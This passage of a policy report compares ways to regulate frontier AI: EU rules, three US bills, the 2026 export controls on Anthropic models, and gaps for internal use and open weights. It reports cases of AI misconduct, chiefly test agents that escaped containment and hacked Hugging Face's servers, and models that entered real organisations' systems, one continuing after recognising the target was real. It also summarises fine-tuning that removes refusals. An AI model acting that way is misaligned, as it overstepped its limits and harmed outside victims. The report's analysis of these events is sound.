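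These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. These powers resemble those of a regulator that recalls faulty cars more than those of the FDA, which must approve new drugs before they are sold.

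AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as "high-risk" must pass a conformity assessment before sale. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks examinations. The seller documents how the system works, manages its risks and makes sure a person can oversee it. For most of these uses, the seller certifies its own compliance, much as American carmakers do, and enters the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through the existing checks for that product.

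The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So a small firm's hiring software will eventually need a certificate, but the frontier model it runs on does not need one. This makes sense for discrimination, which depends on how an employer uses the software, but not for cyberattacks, where most of the danger comes from the model.

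### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three main American proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what happens if officials do nothing.

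| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
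| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each advanced model | Yes |
| If officials do nothing | The developer can release the model | The model stays unreleased | A model that meets the standards can go ahead |

Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR a "licensing regime", but this report classes it as product approval because the permission applies to a model. SAFE AI is closer to a safety-testing requirement with a government veto, and FRONTIER combines registration, audits and an emergency brake. An older Senate bill, S. 5616, would have put frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing under a single AI Safety Review Office, which would have handled both approvals and customer checks.

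### FRONTIER: private verifiers and an emergency brake

Trahan wrote the July version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who is not formally on the revised one. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which left out any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text has three levels:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
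- A developer that has also spent $1 billion on AI in the past three years and earned more than $50 million must register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year.
- Above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which assesses its safety work at least every six months.

A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay on the lowest level, which requires no framework or audit. Officials could only raise the thresholds, but they would need to lower them if better methods keep reducing the compute and money needed to build a dangerous model.

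The verifier must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, much as the FDA judges a drug. But each verifier proposes its own tests when it applies for a licence, and the developer picks the verifier, so a developer could look for a lenient one. The department can revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out not to be safe enough, and can order extra assessments to check the verifier's findings.

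Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, supports a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. The bill undercuts that argument by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier might lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

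The emergency brake works on a strict timetable. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The sequence would be:

- Day 0: the department serves a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too close to allow any.
- Day 10: the developer's last chance to ask for a hearing, at which the department has to justify the order.
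- Day 40: the latest date for the decision, if the developer asked on day 10.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

A federal court in Washington could then review the final order, and the developer could appeal that court's decision. The order would normally stay in force during this process. Before a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims, so a developer could lose access to its best model for 45 days without ordinary judicial review. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, that review might never happen, though the department could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

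This reverses the burden of proof the FDA places on drug makers. To keep a dangerous model off the market, the Secretary would have to prove the danger again every 90 days. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of informal political pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6, but it would remove tools officials might want in an unusual emergency.

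The Act gives few details about the regulator itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the official who would run almost everything. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and set up two reporting systems. The July text funds the register through fees but provides no money for the rest.

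The July version also barred new state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this ban. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the earlier draft the best federal framework so far but thought overriding state laws would make it harmful on balance. Trahan removed this problem in the revision and released a summary of it on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Other terms from July may change too.

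### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

They report no deadline for the decisions and no route of appeal, which both matter more here than in the other bills. If the department could take as long as it liked, officials could keep a model off the market without ever refusing it, as the FDA could with drugs after 1962. If models were approved automatically after 60 days without a decision, as drugs were under the 1938 law, an understaffed office would let untested models through. A deadline that the department could extend once, with written reasons, would limit both problems.

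The SAFE AI bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. According to Hashim and colleagues, that could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill also includes civil penalties, and its sponsors promise due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

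The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released at least three versions of its Mythos model between April and November 2026, so the standards might arrive several model generations late. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would need to hire and train evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It also notes that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing market built from scratch.

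That is a good argument for SAFE AI's approach, which resembles the NRC's use of resident inspectors. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE AI meets all three demands, while FRONTIER fails the first. But SAFE AI would also give one agency the most power, so it needs the clearest appeals process.

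### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's leaked draft is closest to FRONTIER. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft followed proposals the company had been making publicly since June.

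Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER. Hashim thinks that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that passing it could block stronger laws later.

Some of what critics dislike is also in FRONTIER. Both texts set almost identical thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, require the danger to be imminent, and let developers pay the people who check them. The clearest difference in coverage is that FRONTIER also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Hashim's worry about blocking later laws is stronger, because Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it has just settled, and a draft that overrides state laws would weaken the main alternative.

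### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Daniel Carpenter defends the FDA's approval of drugs but is much less sure about approval for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government decision that depends on the results. They give four arguments that it would fit frontier AI badly if legislators simply copied it.

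One difficulty with approving AI models is defining the product. A drug is a fixed molecule at a fixed dose for a named disease, but a model has no single use and behaves differently depending on its instructions, its tools and any later training. A law can partly solve this by approving a particular version of the model together with its safeguards, settings and permitted tools. The FDA does something similar when it approves a drug together with its label and manufacturing process. This approach is harder to apply to AI because these components change more often than a drug, its label or its manufacturing process.

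Another problem is that nobody knows all the ways AI could do harm. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, where people can't put a probability on an outcome and may not even have thought of it. Clinical trials have the advantage of measuring an outcome chosen beforehand, such as deaths from heart disease. But drugs can have unexpected effects too, which is why the FDA collects reports after approval. Regulators can therefore use approval to deal with known dangers and monitoring to look for others. This works much less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

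Many companies may also share responsibility for one AI product. One trains the model, a second adapts it for accountants, a third connects it to payment systems, and a client lets it pay invoices. If it sends money to a fraudster, any of them might be at fault. The developer of the original model should have the main responsibility for testing for dangerous capabilities, since the others can't examine how it was trained or afford to repeat the tests. The company that connects the model to payment systems is better placed to check whether it pays false invoices. The EU's separate rules for models and products roughly follow this division.

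Carpenter and Ezell's remaining doubt is whether approval can handle risks that spread beyond a product's users. Most drugs harm mainly the people who take them, who can read the warnings and decide. A cyberattack using an AI model harms people who never used the model, and a stolen model can be copied across borders. Approval can take bystanders into account, as the EPA does when it considers bees and groundwater before approving a pesticide. Timing is a harder problem, because a decision made just before release may come too late if thieves can steal the model during development.

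*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's 2024 proposal for approving the largest AI projects, tries to solve the timing problem by requiring developers to get approval before a large training run and again before release. Officials would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador lists five difficulties: companies might release models without permission, officials would have to define when a model is ready, the tests might be unreliable, the process has to exclude harmless models early, and the paperwork could become excessive.

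The first decision would prevent some dangers, but officials would not yet have a model to test. They would have to judge the training plan, the security of the building and the competence of the staff, which is close to licensing the developer. The second decision would depend on tests that models can sometimes recognise. *Certified Safe* therefore answers the doubt about timing well and the doubt about unknown harms partly, but it would still need a rule for models that change after release. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of regulation and from better tests before building a full approval system. That was sensible advice in 2024, but following it is riskier in 2026 because models have improved faster than the tests.

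### When an approved model changes

A regulator's approval of a model may not be valid for the versions customers make by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A customer could turn an approved model that refuses dangerous requests into one that does not. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own service. This cost less than $0.20 and removed most of the model's willingness to refuse. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken the safeguards by accident.

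The EU's approach would miss this change. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 25,000 tokens, counting repeats, takes about 1.5 × 10^16 operations, less than two billionths of that limit. Compute is a reasonable guide to whether someone has built a substantially new model, but not to whether they have removed an existing model's safeguards. It is better to regulate the fine-tuning service, because the developer can screen the customer's examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

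A developer can make an approved model more capable without changing its weights, for example by giving it a web browser and letting it run programs. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that additions such as tools and better prompting often improved a model as much as training it with at least five times the compute would have, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. An approval that covered only the weights would still be valid after such additions, but regulators could learn little from it about what the product could now do.

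FRONTIER handles this better than a compute rule would. Under the bill, a new feature, a new option to fine-tune or a release of the weights is a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer must then publish a new report by the time it releases the change. But the definition is circular, since someone has to assess the risk to know whether it needs assessing. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write clearer criteria, and until the department does, the developer decides. Unless it stated otherwise, an emergency order would apply more broadly, covering fine-tuned copies of the banned model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

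Weekly updates would overwhelm a regulator that reviewed each one. If a review took six months, as some drug reviews do, 26 versions of the same model would be waiting at any time, and the public would be using one that was half a year old. The delay could be dangerous if an update fixed a security flaw. Comparing each version only with the previous one would be quick, but it would repeat the mistake the FDA made with hip implants. If every weekly update raised the rate of dangerous answers by 1 percent, the rate would be 68 percent higher after a year.

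A better method already exists for medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker states which parts it may alter, how it will test each alteration and what results it must get. Changes within the plan need no new application. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning likewise need no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one.

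For a frontier model, the plan could require automated tests of every update, with the results compared against those of the version the regulator first approved. An update whose results stayed within the limits could be released the same day. Human reviewers would first have to examine any update that made the model refuse fewer dangerous requests or much better at writing exploits, and any new tool that let it spend money or control machinery. The regulator would keep some of the test questions secret and change them regularly.

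## Voluntary review and export licences in the United States in 2026

No American law requires approval for an AI model before release. But in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, and officials chose which customers could use OpenAI's newest model. Both events came within a month of an order by President Trump that invited developers to submit models for review and said this did not create a licensing requirement.

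### The invitation of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it because he worried it would slow American AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

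*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

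Section 3 of the order cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this limit applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

The order sets no penalty for declining the voluntary review, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

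### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials considered the flaw serious, while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes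 to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Their questions included what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would get the restriction lifted and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June.

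That day Lutnick instead sent Anthropic a second letter, which let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were relying on knowing the customers, because Mythos had a short list of them and Fable was open to anyone.

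Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

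Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for government testing. The company had also installed a stricter filter, which also blocked more harmless coding requests. The dispute was about two models, but it left the company with continuing duties, including some for models it had not yet built.

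### OpenAI's approved customers

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. By then, OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month.

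On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed to the limit as a short-term step towards a broader release, and that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

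OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public order compelled it, but it agreed two weeks after its main competitor lost two models overnight. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have accepted the same request in May.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

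Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out two legal grounds for the controls. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation could support a ban on access from China, but it is hard to see how it covers a civilian user in Canada, such as a nurse.

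Both grounds also require that giving someone access to a model count as an export. Sending someone the weights could count, because they would then have the technology. A person who uses Fable through an app or API never receives the weights. Under the same BIS opinions that left rented chips uncontrolled, such remote use was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the models with ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which programmers write, can legally count as an export. Giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model would not be an export just because a competitor could copy some of its abilities by distillation.

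The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack tool, could themselves be controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters could not stop them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models by name, without identifying any particular kind of answer.

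Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether a prompt is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

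### The August framework and the September accord

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials presented the framework to the leading developers on 4 August.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The government holds the model in a secure environment and limits access by the company's own staff, while officials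 from several agencies review it.

A month later, people in the industry were still asking how to approach the government and who would review their models. One of them summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the White House about how they manage safety inside their companies. It had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December they agreed these deadlines with the administration's AI task force, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

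- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is still voluntary. It sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

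### When an invitation becomes a licence

The four questions that separate the regulatory tools give different answers for each of these measures:

| Measure | What it controls | Who decides | When | If the state says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order and August framework | The model | The developer chooses whether to submit it | Up to 30 days before release to partners | The release can go ahead |
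| Letter of 12 June | Foreign nationals' access to two models | The Commerce Department | Three days after release | Access stays illegal |
| GPT-5.6 request | One model's first customers | Officials, by Altman's account | Before each customer gets access | Legally the sale can go ahead, but OpenAI waited |
| September accord | The company's safety controls | The company, with an auditor it hires | While the company operates | The company carries on |

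Only the letter created a legal licence requirement. In practice it worked like the withdrawal of a product approval, because it applied to two named models and Americans also lost access to them. The September accord is the least like a licence, because it doesn't require anyone to get permission.

The review is harder to classify because its effect depends on what happens to a company that refuses it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that developers who skip the route in the June order now know the bureau can restrict their models (S&P Global, 2026). After that warning, a company has to consider the risk of an export order before refusing.

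Suppose a review would delay a model by the full 30 days, and skipping it brings a chance q of an 18-day shutdown. A shutdown breaks contracts and sends existing customers to competitors, so a day offline costs the company more than a day of delay. If it costs five times as much, the company should submit the model whenever q is above 30 / (18 × 5), or one in three. A cautious company would submit at a lower q, because Lutnick's letter had no end date, so a shutdown could last longer than 18 days. If a day offline cost the same as a day of delay, even a certain 18-day shutdown would cost less than waiting for the review.

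By this test, the review comes close to being a licence only for developers that expect officials to regard their models as dangerous. A company with a weaker model can ignore the invitation at little risk.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the voluntary review system "a licensing system in disguise" and says companies that stay out will probably face retaliation. Londoño also opposes an FDA-style agency for AI, but argues that such an agency would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals.

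The charge about missing procedure is well supported, but the claim about retaliation fits the facts less well. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nor could the company have refused the formal review, because the framework did not exist until August. The case therefore points to a different problem, which is that cooperation gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep selling the model. A licence, by contrast, normally protects its holder until the authority finds a reason to revoke it.

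The government's security case also deserves weight. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein). On that account, the letter was a last resort. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

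Acting within days was reasonable if officials believed the safeguards had failed. But a nationality rule was poorly suited to preventing misuse, because an American criminal could have misused the model just as easily. The rule stopped everyone from using the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality.

### Speed, criteria and appeal

The export letter removed a model from worldwide use in an evening, while the order of 2 June had given officials two months just to design a review. The letter was faster partly because it involved fewer departments. Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

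An urgent order can still include reasons, however. The first letter to Anthropic could have stated what the danger was and what would remove it. The emergency brake in the July text of the FRONTIER Act could be just as fast, but it comes with a right to a hearing, and the bill's thresholds for casualties and damage might have ruled out the Fable order.

The lack of criteria did more lasting damage. The NSA's threshold is classified, the August definitions are vague, and the withdrawal letter of 30 June does not define what would bring the controls back, according to Spencer Fane. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but much less reason to hide which capabilities a model must not have.

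Without a public standard, outsiders also can't rule out a political motive for the export order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and saying whether other companies' models raise the same concern.

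Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. It asked for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and later for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. The company has an interest in limiting a power the government had just used against it, but the House members from both parties were asking for much the same things. The MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory, which could provide the missing legal authority without necessarily providing criteria for approval or a right of appeal.

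An appeal would also have to be quick, because the controls lasted 18 days and the one lawsuit against them ended without a ruling. An emergency order would need a hearing within days, before someone who did not issue it. The evidence would have to be available to the developer or, if it is classified, to lawyers with security clearance.

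## Cases that escape the tools: internal use, open weights and foreign models

Know-your-customer rules require a customer, licensing requires a firm that the state can reach, and safety tests and approvals usually apply when a product goes on sale. Some AI models don't meet all of these conditions. A developer may use a model without selling it, publish its weights for anyone to download, or build it in another country, and a thief may copy it. The table shows how far each tool could apply in these cases if a country had adopted all the tools.

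| Case | KYC rule | Developer licence | Safety-test duty | Registration or approval | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No, because there is no customer | Yes | Only if it starts before internal use | Only if it starts before internal use | Wider drafting |
| Open weights | No, once the weights are public | Yes, for domestic developers | Yes, before publication | Yes, before publication | Wider drafting before publication, nothing afterwards |
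| Foreign model | Only if a domestic company sells or hosts it | Only if the developer wants access to the market | Only if the developer wants access to the market | Only if the developer wants access to the market | Procurement rules for some uses, another country's agreement for the rest |
| Stolen weights | Barely, if the thief rents computing power | Yes, through security conditions | No | Only through security conditions | Wider drafting before the theft, little afterwards |

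### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model for months before selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some models never leave the company. A developer's internal models are often its most capable, and they can help build their successors.

The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an internal model can harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing two models, and a research model available only to its staff did most of the hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. About a month before that alarm, a team had seen agents reach the internet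 without permission.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The prompt said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. A duty to report incidents would have achieved little before July, because the company didn't know it had anything to report.

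The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that its questions cover whether developers' models run in environments the models can't escape. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

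The companies' best defence is an exemption in the EU's AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit fits a planned trial better than an accident. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including this kind of testing, might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

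Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union", and one of the Act's recitals treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. The Act does exempt models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this exemption with the one in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which applies to less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By that standard, the research exemption would not cover a model that staff use every day to build the company's next product.

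Even if this is right, the incidents of 2026 may fall outside the Act, because Pistillo's reading still exempts tests that a company runs before putting a model to use. The recital also excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's case looks weakest for the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, and stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI had already begun releasing it.

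American law has similar gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state laws' definition of a reportable incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A breach that only exposed data might therefore not count. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government order a shutdown after certain incidents, but not after incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an event identical to the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger this power. The bill also applies only to companies that make their technology available to others.

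Lawmakers could close most of this gap by making duties start when a developer first runs a highly capable model with tools that might reach outside systems, whether or not it plans to sell the model. FRONTIER's emergency orders and SAFE AI's embedded evaluators would already apply to internal use. The rules would also have to cover test environments. Testers often remove a model's safeguards, so a law that required more tests without better containment would create more chances of escape.

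Rules drafted more broadly can also burden researchers, though. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models alongside their papers may already have duties under the EU's AI Act that they lack the time, money and expertise to meet. A threshold based on research spending would exempt nearly all of them.

### Weights that anyone can download

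Open-weight models are cheap, and their users can alter them and keep their data on their own machines. This can matter for security. After Hugging Face was attacked, it used a Chinese model on its own servers to respond to the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but Delangue has a point, because the victim of an attack may need to study malicious code that a commercial model's filters would block, and may not want to send its secrets to another company.

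Attackers can use open-weight models too. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee included this assessment in a November report and added that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US government's standards institute also judged the model the most capable open-weight one for hacking so far.

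Mistakes in safety testing do harm for longer when a model's weights are open. Suppose testers miss a dangerous capability and someone discovers it 30 days after release. The developer of a closed model can switch it off that day, but an open model stays in use until better ones replace it, perhaps two years after release. The harm then lasts about 24 times as long. If harm is proportional to time, a regulator that accepts a 1 percent chance of such a mistake in a closed model should accept only about a 0.04 percent chance in an open one.

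This is a strong reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights. The test should imitate what a downloader can do, so testers should first train away the model's refusals and connect it to tools. The developer could also sell access through an API for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared.

The framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would require a government evaluation before a model is released. But the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains. If the model has open weights, a shortage of testers could therefore lead to a release that nobody can undo.

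A wider law can therefore cover domestic developers until they publish a model, though it has much less effect on foreign developers. Zhipu was already on the US Entity List, but the listing doesn't stop it from publishing models.

### Models built abroad

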